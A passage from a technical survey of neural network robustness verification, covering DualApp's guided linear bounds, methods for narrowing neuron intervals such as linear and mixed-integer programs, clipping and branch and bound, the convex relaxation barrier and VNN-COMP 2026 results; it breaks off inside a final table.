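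They then compared the two algorithms at these settings on 16 sigmoid networks, and the gradient algorithm gave the larger radius every time. The comparisons with other tools all used the Monte Carlo version, so they do not show DualApp's best results.

Xue and colleagues argue that gradients beat random draws because they find a more precise inner interval, and that 1,000 draws are enough because further draws cannot improve the interval. The second claim is doubtful for fully connected networks. For the neuron with 784 equally weighted pixels from the section on sampling, ten draws get 3% of the way to the ends of the real interval, and 1,000 draws get only 7%. Further draws add so little that the curve levels off while most of the real interval is still uncovered.

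The results for different step lengths contradict the explanation more directly. A full step usually comes closer to the ends of the real interval than a step of 0.45ε, so it gives a more precise inner interval. If precision were the reason, the full step should have performed better, but it did not.

### Gains on networks with exact intervals

The published curves come from two fully connected and two convolutional networks, each with only one hidden layer. (The paper lists the convolutional networks as having 2 layers, but the neuron counts in its tables confirm that this includes the output layer.) Outer intervals are exact in the first hidden layer, so the inner interval has no overestimation to correct in these networks.

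A full gradient step also gives the real interval exactly in such a network, which makes DualApp's lines the same as NeWise's. A step of 0.45ε covers only 45% of the real interval but gave a larger radius, so a deliberate underestimate worked better on these networks than the exact interval.

The main comparison includes one such network, with a single hidden layer of 50 neurons for Fashion-MNIST:

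| Rule | Average certified radius |
|---|---|
| RobustVerifier | 0.02922 |
| NeWise | 0.03284 |
| DeepCert | 0.03511 |
| VeriNet | 0.03560 |
| DualApp, 1,000 draws | 0.03616 |

DualApp's lead over NeWise is 10%, about the same as on the fully connected networks with five hidden layers. The two radii would have been the same if DualApp had used the exact interval as its inner interval, so the experiments must have used sampled intervals even in the first layer, although the paper's worked example treats that layer as exact. DualApp's lead over VeriNet is 1.6%, which is also within the range for deeper fully connected networks.

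A gain of the usual size over these two rules can therefore arise without any overestimation. Inner intervals may still provide useful information in deeper layers, where overestimation occurs.

### A hypothesis about where the tangent touches

The guided rule may help mainly because it moves the tangents away from the ends of the interval. For example, if a sigmoid neuron's real and outer intervals are both [1, 3], every tangent is a valid upper line. The table compares three tangent positions for this neuron.

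| Upper tangent touches at | Share of the way from the middle to the end | Gap at 1 | Gap at 3 | Gap area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0.045 | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| 2.45 | 45% | 0.083 | 0.008 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 100% | 0.131 | 0 | 0.079 |

Moving the tangent from the end to 2.45 halves the gap area and widens the gap at z = 3 only slightly. Moving it further, to the middle, reduces the area again, but the gap at z = 3 becomes four times as large.

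Minimising gap area alone would put the tangent point in the middle, so it cannot explain why 0.45ε was the best step. With one hidden layer, back-substitution produces a linear function of the input, whose minimum over the box lies at a corner, and only the gaps at that corner affect the bound. The verifier uses the upper line for neurons that reduce the margin when their output rises, and the worst corner tends to raise their output. The tangent should therefore touch somewhat to the right of the middle.

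How far to the right the tangents should touch depends on how far the worst input moves each neuron toward the end of its range. In a monotone network, the same input moves every neuron all the way, so the tangents should touch at the ends. Suppose instead that 50 neurons have independent, normally distributed weights and influence the bound equally. Each neuron then moves only about 1/√50, or 14%, of the way to its end, because each pixel moves some neurons toward their ends and others away. Trained networks probably fall between these two cases, as does the best measured step of 45%.

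The results on deeper networks partly fit this explanation. In a convolutional network with 3×3 filters, a first-layer neuron for MNIST depends on only nine pixels. If they have equal weights, 1,000 random draws get about 60% of the way from the middle of the neuron's input range to its ends. A second-layer neuron depends on 25 pixels, and the draws get about 37% of the way if the network is nearly linear over the box. Where the proposed tangents are valid, they touch the curve between VeriNet's midpoint and NeWise's endpoint. DualApp beat both rules by several percent on most convolutional networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. In fully connected networks, random draws leave the tangent near the middle, and DualApp was barely ahead of VeriNet.

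The result for convolutional networks with one hidden layer fits less well. In the calculation, 100 draws would already get about 47% of the way to the ends, close to the best gradient step, but the radius kept rising until about 1,000 draws. The curve may be nearly flat in this range, or the calculation's equal weights may be misleading.

The printed fallback formula uses the wrong endpoint, which is another possible explanation. If the code contains the same error, it could make shorter steps look better than they are, because the error disappears with a full step on a network with one hidden layer, where the inner and outer endpoints coincide. But the error should have its strongest effect at the shortest steps, and the radius peaked at a step of 0.45ε, so the error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

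### An experiment that would separate the explanations

An ablation (a test that removes one component of a method) could replace the inner interval with a fixed rule. For each neuron, the verifier would pick two points, each a fixed fraction t of the way from the pre-activation on the original image to one end of the outer interval. It would propose tangents at these points and, where a tangent is not valid, use the closest valid one. This takes one run of the network per image, with no random draws or gradients.

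The experiment would try values of t from 0 to 1 on networks with several hidden layers, using the correct fallback endpoint throughout. If the best fixed t matched DualApp's certified radius, the inner interval would have helped only by giving the tangents a good average position. If DualApp's radius were still larger, its estimates would contain useful information about individual neurons. On small networks, one could also compute the real interval with a slow exact solver and take the same share of it, to measure how much a perfect estimate would add.

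In existing tests at t = 0, the rule of Xiao, Bai and colleagues, which uses only the pre-activation on the original image, usually beat both VeriNet and DeepCert. Comparing this rule directly with DualApp would show what DualApp's 1,000 draws add.

Another important baseline would be the methods of Chevalier and colleagues and of König and colleagues, which optimise the lines by searching directly for good touching points and need no estimate of the real interval. If DualApp benefits mainly from moving its tangents inwards, either method should achieve most of the same gain. There appears to be no published comparison of DualApp with these methods, and no independent replication of DualApp's experiments.

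## Shrinking the outer interval itself

Guided lines don't change the outer interval of the current layer, so they cannot improve a chord, which depends only on that interval. For the sigmoid neuron with the real interval [1, 2] and the outer interval [0, 4], the chord accounted for 90% of the gap area that remained after guidance. If a verifier first narrows the outer interval to [0.5, 3], the chord's gap area over the real interval falls from 0.133 to 0.059, and the total for both lines halves from 0.148 to 0.074.

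Several methods can narrow an outer interval while keeping it sound. Most take much more computation than back-substitution, and some give intervals that hold for only part of the input region.

### Solving a program for each neuron

The most direct method is to minimise and maximise a neuron's pre-activation over the relaxed network, with the input region and the lines of all earlier layers as constraints. The two optimal values are the ends of the new interval. These linear programs can use both lower lines of an unstable ReLU at once, so the interval is never wider than the one from back-substitution with a single choice of lines.

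The linear program does not always give a narrower interval than back-substitution. In the small ReLU network from the first section, z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 has the real interval [−1, 1], but both methods give [−1, 2]. The linear program reaches 2 because at the input (1, 0) the relaxation allows both first-layer neurons to output 1.5.

A mixed-integer program removes this error. For every unstable ReLU it adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

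0 ≤ a ≤ uδ and z ≤ a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force a = 0 when δ = 0 and a = z when δ = 1. The maximum of z₃ is then exactly 1. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, the two upper constraints would combine into the chord, so all the extra precision comes from requiring δ to be 0 or 1. This requirement also makes the program slow to solve, since each unstable ReLU in the earlier layers can double the number of cases. A verifier can stop the solver early, because the bound proved by then is sound.

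The constraints contain l and u, so narrower intervals in early layers also help the solver in later ones. Similarly, Reluplex performed better when Li and colleagues gave it their bounds on hidden neurons. A mixed-integer program of this kind cannot represent a sigmoid exactly, because a sigmoid has no linear pieces, but the linear program works for any activation function with linear bounds.

The possible gain is large, since Marzari and colleagues found α-CROWN's output ranges 39% too wide on one MNIST image. For linear programs, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, tested a verifier that solves one for every interval end. Their input regions were balls in the Euclidean norm, not boxes, and they used 200 images per network:

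| Network | α-CROWN | Linear programs for every neuron |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small fully connected | 1.5%, 1.2 s | 9%, 75 s |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0%, 17 s | 10%, 0.6 h |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (CNN-C) | 24.5%, 5.8 s | 24.5%, 0.3 h |

The percentages are the share of images proved robust and correctly classified, and the times are averages per image. On the CIFAR-10 network, the linear programs took nearly 200 times as long and proved no more images robust. They were too slow to run on the six other networks in the comparison.

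### Skipping neurons with the help of the inner interval

A verifier can skip some of these programs if it knows an inner interval [p, q]. The true right end lies between q and u, so no sound method can lower u by more than u − q. If this difference is small, the program is not worth solving.

For z₃, the outer interval is [−1, 2], and the unperturbed input gives the value −1. The left end is therefore already exact, and only the right end needs a program. For an unstable ReLU with p < 0 < q, the area of the triangle relaxation can fall by at most

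(|l|u − |p|q)/2

With the outer interval [−2, 2] and the inner interval [−1.9, 1.95], even a perfect solver could reduce the area by only 7%.

Tightening should start with neurons whose inner interval lies entirely on one side of zero. If a ReLU has the outer interval [−1, 2] and every observed pre-activation is positive, solving a single optimization program for the left end may prove that the neuron is always on, which makes its relaxation exact. If the search has found values of both signs, no method can prove that the neuron is always on or always off over the whole region.

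This saves little if the inner interval comes from random draws on images, because u − q then stays large even for neurons whose outer interval is already exact. A gradient search is better here, and one step of it still takes far less computation than two linear programs.

### Optimising the bounds of hidden neurons

Back-substitution can also narrow a neuron's interval if the verifier optimises the earlier lines for that neuron alone. This is the slope optimisation described earlier, but the objective is an end of the hidden neuron's interval instead of the margin. The verifier adjusts the slopes or tangent points of the earlier layers, and the interval is sound after any number of steps.

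As with gradient searches, the amount of computation grows with the number of hidden neurons, because each end of each interval has its own best set of slopes. According to *Clip-and-Verify*, existing implementations therefore compute the hidden intervals once at the start, for example with α-CROWN, and then optimise only the output bound. Recomputing all the intervals is slow even without optimisation. In the paper's example, a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, one full pass takes about 10 seconds per subproblem.

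### Relaxing a ReLU over all its inputs

The triangle relaxation treats a ReLU as a function of one number, its pre-activation. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson et al., 2020) instead treats it as a function of all the values that feed into it, and derives the tightest convex relaxation when those values range over a box.

Take the first neuron of the small network, a₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), with both inputs in [−1, 1]. The chord gives a₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1. The new relaxation has two upper bounds:

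a₁ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₁ ≤ x₂ + 1

The chord is their average, so the smaller of the two is never looser than the chord. At the input (1, −1), the neuron outputs 0 and the second bound is also 0, but the chord allows 1. The corresponding bounds for the second neuron are a₂ ≤ x₁ + 1 and a₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Hence

z₃ = a₁ + a₂ − 1 ≤ (x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₂) − 1 = 1

This is the exact right end, which the linear program with triangles missed.

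The new relaxation's advantage over the chord can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds n inputs from [−1, 1], and half of them are 1 and half are −1. The pre-activation and the output are then both 0, but the chord's upper bound on the output is n/2. The new relaxation is exact at this point, as it is at every corner of the box.

However, a neuron with 20 inputs can need up to 1.8 million inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a procedure that finds, in linear time, the inequality that a given point violates most. Their tool OptC2V solves a linear program, adds the inequalities that its solution violates, and solves it again. A faster tool, FastC2V, uses one upper bound per neuron in back-substitution and replaces these bounds with better ones from the new family. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues report that, on networks from ERAN's public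 collection, FastC2V did better than even the best possible verifier that uses the triangle for every neuron.

*Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (De Palma, Behl and colleagues, 2021) solves the same relaxation through its dual. The dual attaches a non-negative multiplier to each inequality, and every choice of multipliers gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. The Active Set solver starts with the triangle's constraints and gradually adds multipliers for violated inequalities. A second solver, Saddle Point, needs memory proportional only to the network's size. Both run on graphics processors and gave better bounds than standard solvers in about a tenth of the time.

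The new relaxation still needs narrow intervals. De Palma and colleagues point out that an earlier version, without pre-activation intervals, could be looser than the triangle. For example, if a₁ and a₂ each lie in [0, 2], the tightest relaxation of the small network's last neuron over that box allows a₃ = 1.5 at a₁ = a₂ = 1. The chord on [−1, 2] allows only 1.33 there, and the chord on the real interval gives the exact value, 1. The box includes points where a₁ and a₂ are both large, which cannot happen in the network. The interval from back-substitution partly accounts for this.

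### Relaxing several neurons together

A relaxation over several neurons can include this dependence directly. In the small network, |z₁| + |z₂| never exceeds 2, so a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. No constraint on a₁ or a₂ alone can express this bound, and adding the bound to the linear program gives z₃ ≤ 1. PRIMA, a verifier from 2022, finds such constraints for groups of neurons by approximating the convex hull of their joint values. The exact hull quickly becomes impractical to compute as the groups grow.

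The results depend heavily on how a verifier uses the constraints. *Clip-and-Verify* lists results on oval22, a VNN-COMP benchmark on which attacks leave at most 29 properties to prove. MN-BaB, which combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound, proved 19, while β-CROWN, which does not use such constraints, proved 20, though the two ran on different machines. BICCOS, a newer verifier in the CROWN family that adds multi-neuron constraints while it branches, proved 25.

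### Semidefinite constraints for Euclidean balls

Semidefinite relaxations relate neurons through a matrix whose entries stand for products of pairs of neuron values. They are often much tighter than linear relaxations, but a layer with n neurons needs about n² variables, and the computation grows with the cube of n. Chiu and colleagues use the theory of semidefinite programming to derive a linear bound with only one extra parameter per layer.

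The method is for input regions that are Euclidean balls. Back-substitution usually encloses the ball in a box before choosing its lines. The corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, so the lines have to cover inputs outside the region. The method keeps the slopes but computes a better constant term for the ball.

Suppose that the region is the unit disc and the verifier needs a lower bound on −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂). The chords on [−1, 1] give

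−x₁/2 − x₂/2 − 1

On the disc, the constant can be −0.707 instead of −1. The smallest value of the whole expression then rises from −1.707 to −1.414, which is the true minimum. With n neurons and a ball centred at zero, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n. Back-substitution also computes the hidden intervals, so a better constant can narrow those too.

On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons, the method proved 63.5% of images robust, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN and 6% for BICCOS. No verifier could have exceeded 72.5%, because an attack succeeded on the remaining images. However, Chiu and colleagues had trained the networks so that their outputs change slowly with the input, and a simple estimate from each layer's Lipschitz constant already proved 47.5%. Only one network, a fully connected one for MNIST, was small enough for the full semidefinite program, which proved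 53% of images robust, compared with 32.5% for the faster method. In most robustness benchmarks the input region is itself a box, so this advantage disappears at the input.

### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

Branch and bound narrows intervals by dividing the problem. With the correct score 1.5 − a₃, the small network is robust by a margin of 0.5, but one pass of back-substitution gave −0.5. The verifier can split the first neuron at zero, and in the second case below also the second neuron:

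1. If z₁ ≤ 0, then a₁ = 0 and z₃ ≤ (z₂/2 + 1) − 1 = (x₁ − x₂)/2 ≤ 1.
2. If z₁ ≥ 0, then a₁ = z₁, but the chord for a₂ still gives z₃ ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ ≤ 2.
   - If also z₂ ≤ 0, then z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 ≤ 1.
   - If also z₂ ≥ 0, then z₃ = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1.

In each of the three final subproblems, a₃ is at most 1 and the margin is at least 0.5, so the network is robust. The three subproblems cover the whole box, so the largest of their upper bounds on z₃ is also a sound upper bound for the original problem. In this example, it gives the exact interval for z₃.

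The verifier can instead halve the input region. If x₂ ranges only over [0, 1], the first-layer intervals shrink from [−2, 2] to [−1, 2] and [−2, 1], and back-substitution gives z₃ ≤ 1.67. The other half gives the same bound by symmetry. Further halving brings the bound closer to 1, and the method works for any activation function.

After k rounds of splitting there can be 2ᵏ subproblems, which is more than a billion for k = 30. Halving the range of each of n inputs once gives 2ⁿ parts, so verifiers usually split the input region when there are few inputs and the neurons when there are many. De Palma and colleagues identify computing a bound for each subproblem as the main bottleneck. On lsnc, a VNN-COMP benchmark for neural controllers, α,β-CROWN processed 142 million subproblems to prove 40 properties. It took only 115 seconds because a graphics processor handles many subproblems at once.

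### Using the property to discard inputs

A verifier only has to rule out inputs that violate the property, so it can assume a violation when computing bounds. *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) adds the violation as a constraint to the relaxed network. It then solves linear programs to find the ranges still possible for every input and unstable ReLU.

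Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1]. The wrong class scores y₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the correct class scores y₂ = x₁ + x₂ + 2.5, which is always positive. The pre-activation x₃ = x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−2, 2], so the chord is x₃/2 + 1 and the margin satisfies

y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5 ≥ −0.5

This does not prove robustness. But a violation would need y₂ − y₁ ≤ 0, and so x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3. Within the box, this is possible only if x₁ is in [−1, 0] and x₂ in [−1, −2/3]. For these inputs, x₃ lies in [−1/3, 1]. On this interval the chord is 0.75x₃ + 0.25, and a second round of back-substitution gives

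y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ + 2.25 ≥ 0.25

Every input that could still have been a violation therefore has a positive margin, which proves the property.

The input (1, −1) gives x₃ = 2, so [−1/3, 1] is not an outer interval for the original region. For the discarded inputs, the calculation shows only that the margin is positive, so it does not prove a margin of 0.25 everywhere. The assumption also involves only one wrong class, so the verifier has to repeat the refinement for every class it has not yet ruled out.

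Each round takes two linear programs for each input variable and two for each unstable ReLU, or at least 1,568 for an MNIST image. DeepSRGR, a tool by Yang and colleagues, proved robustness for larger radii than DeepPoly did on MNIST and ACAS Xu networks. In a variant that allows a small probability of misclassification, its bounds were up to 100 times better.

### Clipping the input box

*Clip-and-Verify* applies the same idea inside branch and bound, but without a general solver. A split adds a condition such as z₁ ≤ 0 to the subproblem. If z₁ is in the first layer, this condition is already a linear constraint on the input. For a deeper neuron, the verifier uses the linear lower bound on z₁ from back-substitution. If that bound is positive at some input, z₁ is also positive there, so the input is outside the subproblem.

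Constraints can also come from the output. The property holds wherever the linear lower bound on the margin is positive, so the verifier can discard those inputs even if the bound is negative elsewhere in the box.

The paper's example has the inputs x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1], and two ReLUs with the pre-activations

z₁ = x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 and z₂ = 5x₁ − x₂ − 7

Their intervals are [−2, 22] and [−13, 5]. The property is that a₁ − a₂ is never negative. One subproblem has z₁ ≤ 0, which means x₁ ≤ 7x₂ − 6.

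*Relaxed clipping* uses the constraint to shrink the box. Since x₂ ≤ 1, the constraint implies x₁ ≤ 1, and since x₁ ≥ −1, it implies x₂ ≥ 5/7. In general, the method finds the new limit for one input by setting all the others to the values that make the constraint easiest to satisfy. On the smaller box, z₂ ranges over [−13, −19/7], so the second neuron is always off. The linear bounds already stored for every neuron still hold on the smaller box, so the verifier can reevaluate them instead of running a new full pass. In the paper's large example, this takes 0.3 seconds instead of 10.

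*Complete clipping* bounds each neuron directly. When z₁ ≤ 0, subtracting βz₁ with β ≥ 0 cannot lower a value. With β = 5,

z₂ ≤ z₂ − 5z₁ = 34x₂ − 37 ≤ −3

which is slightly better than −19/7 and exact for this subproblem. Every non-negative β gives a sound bound. The best one is either 0 or a value at which the coefficient of some input becomes zero, so the verifier can find it by sorting these values. If there are several constraints, it improves one multiplier at a time. This took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations, with similar accuracy.

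Complete clipping also lowers the upper bound on z₁ to 0, so both neurons are off, a₁ − a₂ = 0, and the property holds in this subproblem. It fails on the whole box, since the input (2, 1) gives z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, and the output is −1. If the verifier used the clipped interval for z₂ in the other subproblem, z₁ ≥ 0, it would treat the second neuron as off there too and wrongly report the property as proved. The verifier must store clipped intervals separately for each subproblem and reuse them only in subproblems split from it.

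The next table shows the results on three benchmarks where the verifier splits the input region. The times are totals for all properties proved.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc (neural controllers) | 142 million subproblems, 115 s | 66 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
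| nn4sys (computer systems) | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always left the fewest subproblems, reducing their number by as much as 96% on lsnc, but on nn4sys the extra work per subproblem took more time than it saved. The number of properties proved hardly changed on these benchmarks. On a harder task, a stability proof for a quadrotor controller over an enlarged region, only complete clipping finished within three days, taking 29 hours.

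The gains were smaller for image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. On a CIFAR-100 benchmark, clipping raised the number of properties β-CROWN proved from 119 to 126, where at most 168 were possible. On oval22, it raised the number BICCOS proved from 25 to 27, so narrower intervals can still help a verifier that already relates several neurons to each other. The method is now part of α,β-CROWN.

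### Narrower intervals with guided lines

Narrowing the interval tightens the chord, while guidance chooses among the tangents. Narrowing also makes more tangents valid. DualApp has to reject a proposed tangent at 0.8 when the left end is −2, but can accept it when the left end is −1. The verifier should therefore narrow the interval before choosing the lines.

Clipping and branch-and-bound are the easiest methods to combine with guided lines, because both work for S-shaped functions. Each subproblem should use only the sampled inputs that lie in it. An input from outside can lead the verifier to choose a tangent far from the values that occur in the subproblem, although the lines remain sound. After many splits, a subproblem may contain few or no samples, and the verifier would have to draw new ones or use an unguided rule.

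Guidance helps a linear program less, because the program can include several tangents for the same neuron instead of just one. For ReLUs, the relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues improves only the upper bounds, so a guided slope is still useful for the lower line. The bound by Chiu and colleagues is sound for any slope, including a guided one.

A tighter line can loosen the bound from back-substitution, as shown in the second section, so a combined verifier should also compute the margin with the original intervals and keep the better result.

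The papers by Yang, Tjandraatmadja and De Palma and their colleagues appeared before DualApp. *Clip-and-Verify* and *SDP-CROWN* do not test guided lines, and DualApp does not test any of these narrowing methods. A direct comparison could run DualApp's rule and an unguided rule inside the same branch-and-bound verifier, with and without clipping. The advantage of guidance should shrink when clipping narrows the outer intervals if guidance mainly compensates for their width, but most of it should remain if guidance mainly gives the tangents a better average position.

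## Measuring looseness with attacks and samples

Inner estimates can also show how loose a relaxation is. A verifier bounds an unknown quantity from one side, and results on tested inputs bound it from the other. Neither bound is off by more than the gap between them.

### Interval widths at one neuron

Because the inner, real and outer intervals are nested,

outer width / real width ≤ outer width / inner width

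We can compute the right-hand side without knowing the real interval. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the outer interval [−2, 2], and the observed pre-activations range from −0.9 to 1. The outer interval has width 4 and the observed range has width 1.9, so the outer interval is at most 4/1.9, or about 2.1, times as wide as the real one. If the real interval is [−1, 1], the true factor is 2.

A good search makes this limit quite precise. For x₆ in the small sigmoid network from the second section, one full gradient step gives the inner interval [−0.262, 1.262], and the outer interval is [−0.432, 1.429]. The outer interval is therefore at most 22.1% wider than the true range, and the actual excess is 21.5%.

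A poor search makes a tight interval look loose. For the first-layer neuron with 784 equally weighted pixels, the outer interval is exact, but 1,000 random draws cover only about 7% of it, which gives a ratio of 15. A single gradient step reduces the ratio to 1. In the small ReLU network, the gradient search from the centre found only the value −1 for z₃, so the inner width is zero and the ratio puts no limit on the looseness. A large ratio is therefore a reason to search harder before concluding that the relaxation is loose.

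The ratio measures the looseness of the interval, not of the linear bounds built from it. In the first hidden layer, the linear bounds on a sigmoid still leave gaps even though every outer interval is exact. A ReLU with the real interval [1, 2] and the outer interval [0.5, 4] has a ratio of 3.5, but its relaxation is exact because the neuron is always on.

Gap area is a more direct measure. A sound line never crosses the function on the outer interval, so the area between them never shrinks as the interval widens. The area over the real interval therefore lies between the areas over the inner and outer intervals. For the ReLU with the outer interval [−2, 2], the chord's gap area is 1.45 over the observed range, 1.5 over [−1, 1], and 2 over the outer interval.

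### Margins, radii and accuracies at the output

The same comparison works for the whole network, with an attack in place of the inner interval. In each row of this table, the values never decrease from left to right.

| From the verifier | Unknown true value | From the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound on the margin | Smallest margin in the region | Smallest margin found |
| Certified radius | True radius | Size of the smallest successful perturbation |
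| Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attacked accuracy |

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the network classifies every input in the image's region correctly. Attacked accuracy is the share for which the network classifies the image itself correctly and the attack finds no misclassified input in the region.

The gap between two margins is hard to compare across networks, because multiplying all class scores by ten multiplies the gap by ten without changing any classification. This scaling does not change the ratio between two radii. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy is the share of images for which the verifier found no proof of robustness and the attack found no adversarial example.

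### Why the gap does not show which side is weak

In the small ReLU network with the correct score 1.5 − a₃, back-substitution gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin. A gradient attack stays at the centre, where the margin is 1.5, leaving a gap of 2 between the attack and the bound. The true minimum margin is 0.5, so the relaxation and the attack are each off by 1.

The one-input network with the margin 1 − max(0, 1000x − 998) also has a gap of 2. The chord gives a bound of −1, while an attack started from the centre finds no margin below 1. The bound is exact, so the whole gap comes from the attack. A tighter relaxation could not raise the bound, but random restarts would eventually find the misclassification.

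The bound and the attack result alone are not enough to distinguish the two gaps. We can distinguish them with an exact solver, but only on networks small enough for it to finish.

### The best possible lines

By 2019, researchers had published many rules for relaxing activation functions. Salman and colleagues asked how much even the best of them could achieve. For each neuron, they took the smallest convex set containing the activation function's graph on the outer interval. For an unstable ReLU, this set is the triangle. For tanh on an interval around zero, its boundary consists of two straight segments and parts of the curve.

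They then solved linear programs to compute the interval of each hidden neuron, layer by layer, and finally to bound the margin. No method that relaxes each activation function separately, on an interval computed in the same way, can give a better bound. This limit also applies to DualApp's guided lines, because they are sound on the whole outer interval and so the region between them contains the same convex set.

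Salman and colleagues tested only ReLU networks. These ranged from one hidden layer to nine layers of 500 neurons and included several convolutional designs. They were trained normally, on attacked images, or with a loss computed from a linear relaxation. The experiments took about 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 machines and used more than 22 years of processor time.

One experiment measured radii on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. It compared the optimal relaxation with a fast method by Wong and Kolter, which amounts to back-substitution with one upper and one lower line per neuron. The table shows averages for four of the MNIST networks.

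| Network | Training | Radius, fast method | Radius, optimal relaxation | Smallest successful perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | normal | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional | attacked images | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional | relaxation | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| Nine layers of 500 | attacked images | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 |

On these networks, the optimal relaxation closed only 7% to 15% of the gap. On all MNIST networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest successful perturbation was still about 1.5 to 5 times the optimal relaxation's radius. On CIFAR-10 the factor was about 1.5 to 2.

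The radii for the optimal relaxation are approximate because, to save time, the search stopped once it had narrowed the radius to within 5% of the fast method's value. Several of the reported gains are exactly 5%. An error of this size is too small to explain a factor of two or more.

Training with the relaxation reduced the gap on MNIST, but not consistently on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the median gap for networks trained this way was 32% to 43% of the attack's value, compared with 25% to 43% for networks trained on attacked images. The gap therefore depends on the network as well as the verifier.

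### What an exact solver added

The radius experiment had no exact answers, so it could not rule out that the attack was weak. A second experiment measured accuracy on the MNIST test set and included a mixed-integer solver with a limit of one hour per problem. The solver finished on all the networks trained with the relaxation. The table shows the results for those networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons and trained for the ε in its row. (The paper reports the corresponding error rates.)

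| ε | Attacked accuracy | Exact robust accuracy | Certified accuracy, optimal relaxation | Error of the attack | Error of the relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 1.06 points | 2.79 points |
| 0.2 | 66.15% | 63.67% | 62.50% | 2.48 points | 1.17 points |
| 0.3 | 42.71% | 40.15% | 39.83% | 2.56 points | 0.32 points |
| 0.4 | 18.15% | 16.83% | 16.38% | 1.32 points | 0.45 points |

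The total gap is almost the same at ε = 0.1 (3.85 points) and ε = 0.2 (3.65 points), but the relaxation accounts for 72% of it at ε = 0.1 and only 32% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.3, nearly all of the gap comes from the attack.

The solver often ran out of time on the other networks, but its partial results can still show whether the relaxation or the attack caused most of the gap between certified and attacked accuracy. On a network of the same size, trained on attacked images at ε = 0.1, attacked accuracy was 84.1% and certified accuracy was 38.4%. The solver bounded the true robust accuracy between 65.6% and 83.8%. The relaxation therefore failed to certify at least 27% of the images even though they were robust, while the attack failed to break at most 19% that were vulnerable. On a normally trained network at ε = 0.05, the solver's bounds were 6% and 46.6%, too far apart to show which caused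 most of the gap.

These results support the conclusion that better lines alone could not make verification tight for networks that were not trained to be verifiable. They do not show how much the lines for S-shaped functions could still be improved. A similar experiment on sigmoid networks would show how close DualApp's lines come to the best possible ones.

### What the barrier covers

Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to CROWN, DeepPoly, Fast-Lin and many related methods, including those that work with the dual problem.

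The barrier also applies to one dual method that had seemed to avoid it by keeping the exact activation function. The method replaces the equations that connect the layers with penalties for violating them. Once the penalty weights are fixed, each neuron contributes the minimum of a linear function over the points (z, σ(z)) on its curve. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex set containing it. Salman and colleagues use this fact to prove that the best weights give exactly the bound of the optimal relaxation.

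The barrier depends on how the verifier obtains its intervals. In the small ReLU network, the linear program finds the exact maximum of a₃ once an exact solver supplies the interval of z₃ (see the second section). A method that narrows the outer interval by other means can therefore get past the barrier while still using the triangle relaxation.

The barrier also does not limit semidefinite relaxations, multi-neuron relaxations, branch and bound, or Tjandraatmadja and colleagues' relaxation of a ReLU over all its inputs.

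### Proved, refuted and unresolved in 2026

The best current tools leave far fewer cases undecided. Ladner and colleagues list results on 24 benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in total, for the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026. The table shows the results of the winner, α,β-CROWN, with and without the problems from safeNLP, a benchmark of small sentence classifiers that supplied almost a third of the total.

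| | All benchmarks | Without safeNLP |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 1,982 (58.8%) | 1,564 (68.2%) |
| Refuted | 1,182 (35.0%) | 520 (22.7%) |
| Not solved | 209 (6.2%) | 209 (9.1%) |

These shares depend heavily on how the organisers and participants chose the problems. For CIFAR-100, the benchmark's designers removed images that plain CROWN could verify, and α,β-CROWN left 40 of the remaining 200 problems unsolved. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights, no tool proved any of the 45 properties. α,β-CROWN refuted 36 and left 9 open.

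How a network computes a function also matters. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that stable ReLUs become unstable while the function stays the same. An attack on the output still targets the same function, but the verifier has more neurons to relax. The top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, still solved all 120 problems, but PyRAT, which placed third overall, solved only 78%.

Undecided images can make it impossible to say which of two networks is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list results for six image classifiers trained for certification, with 10,000 test images each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5% of the images overall. For two CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, the results were as follows:

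| Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
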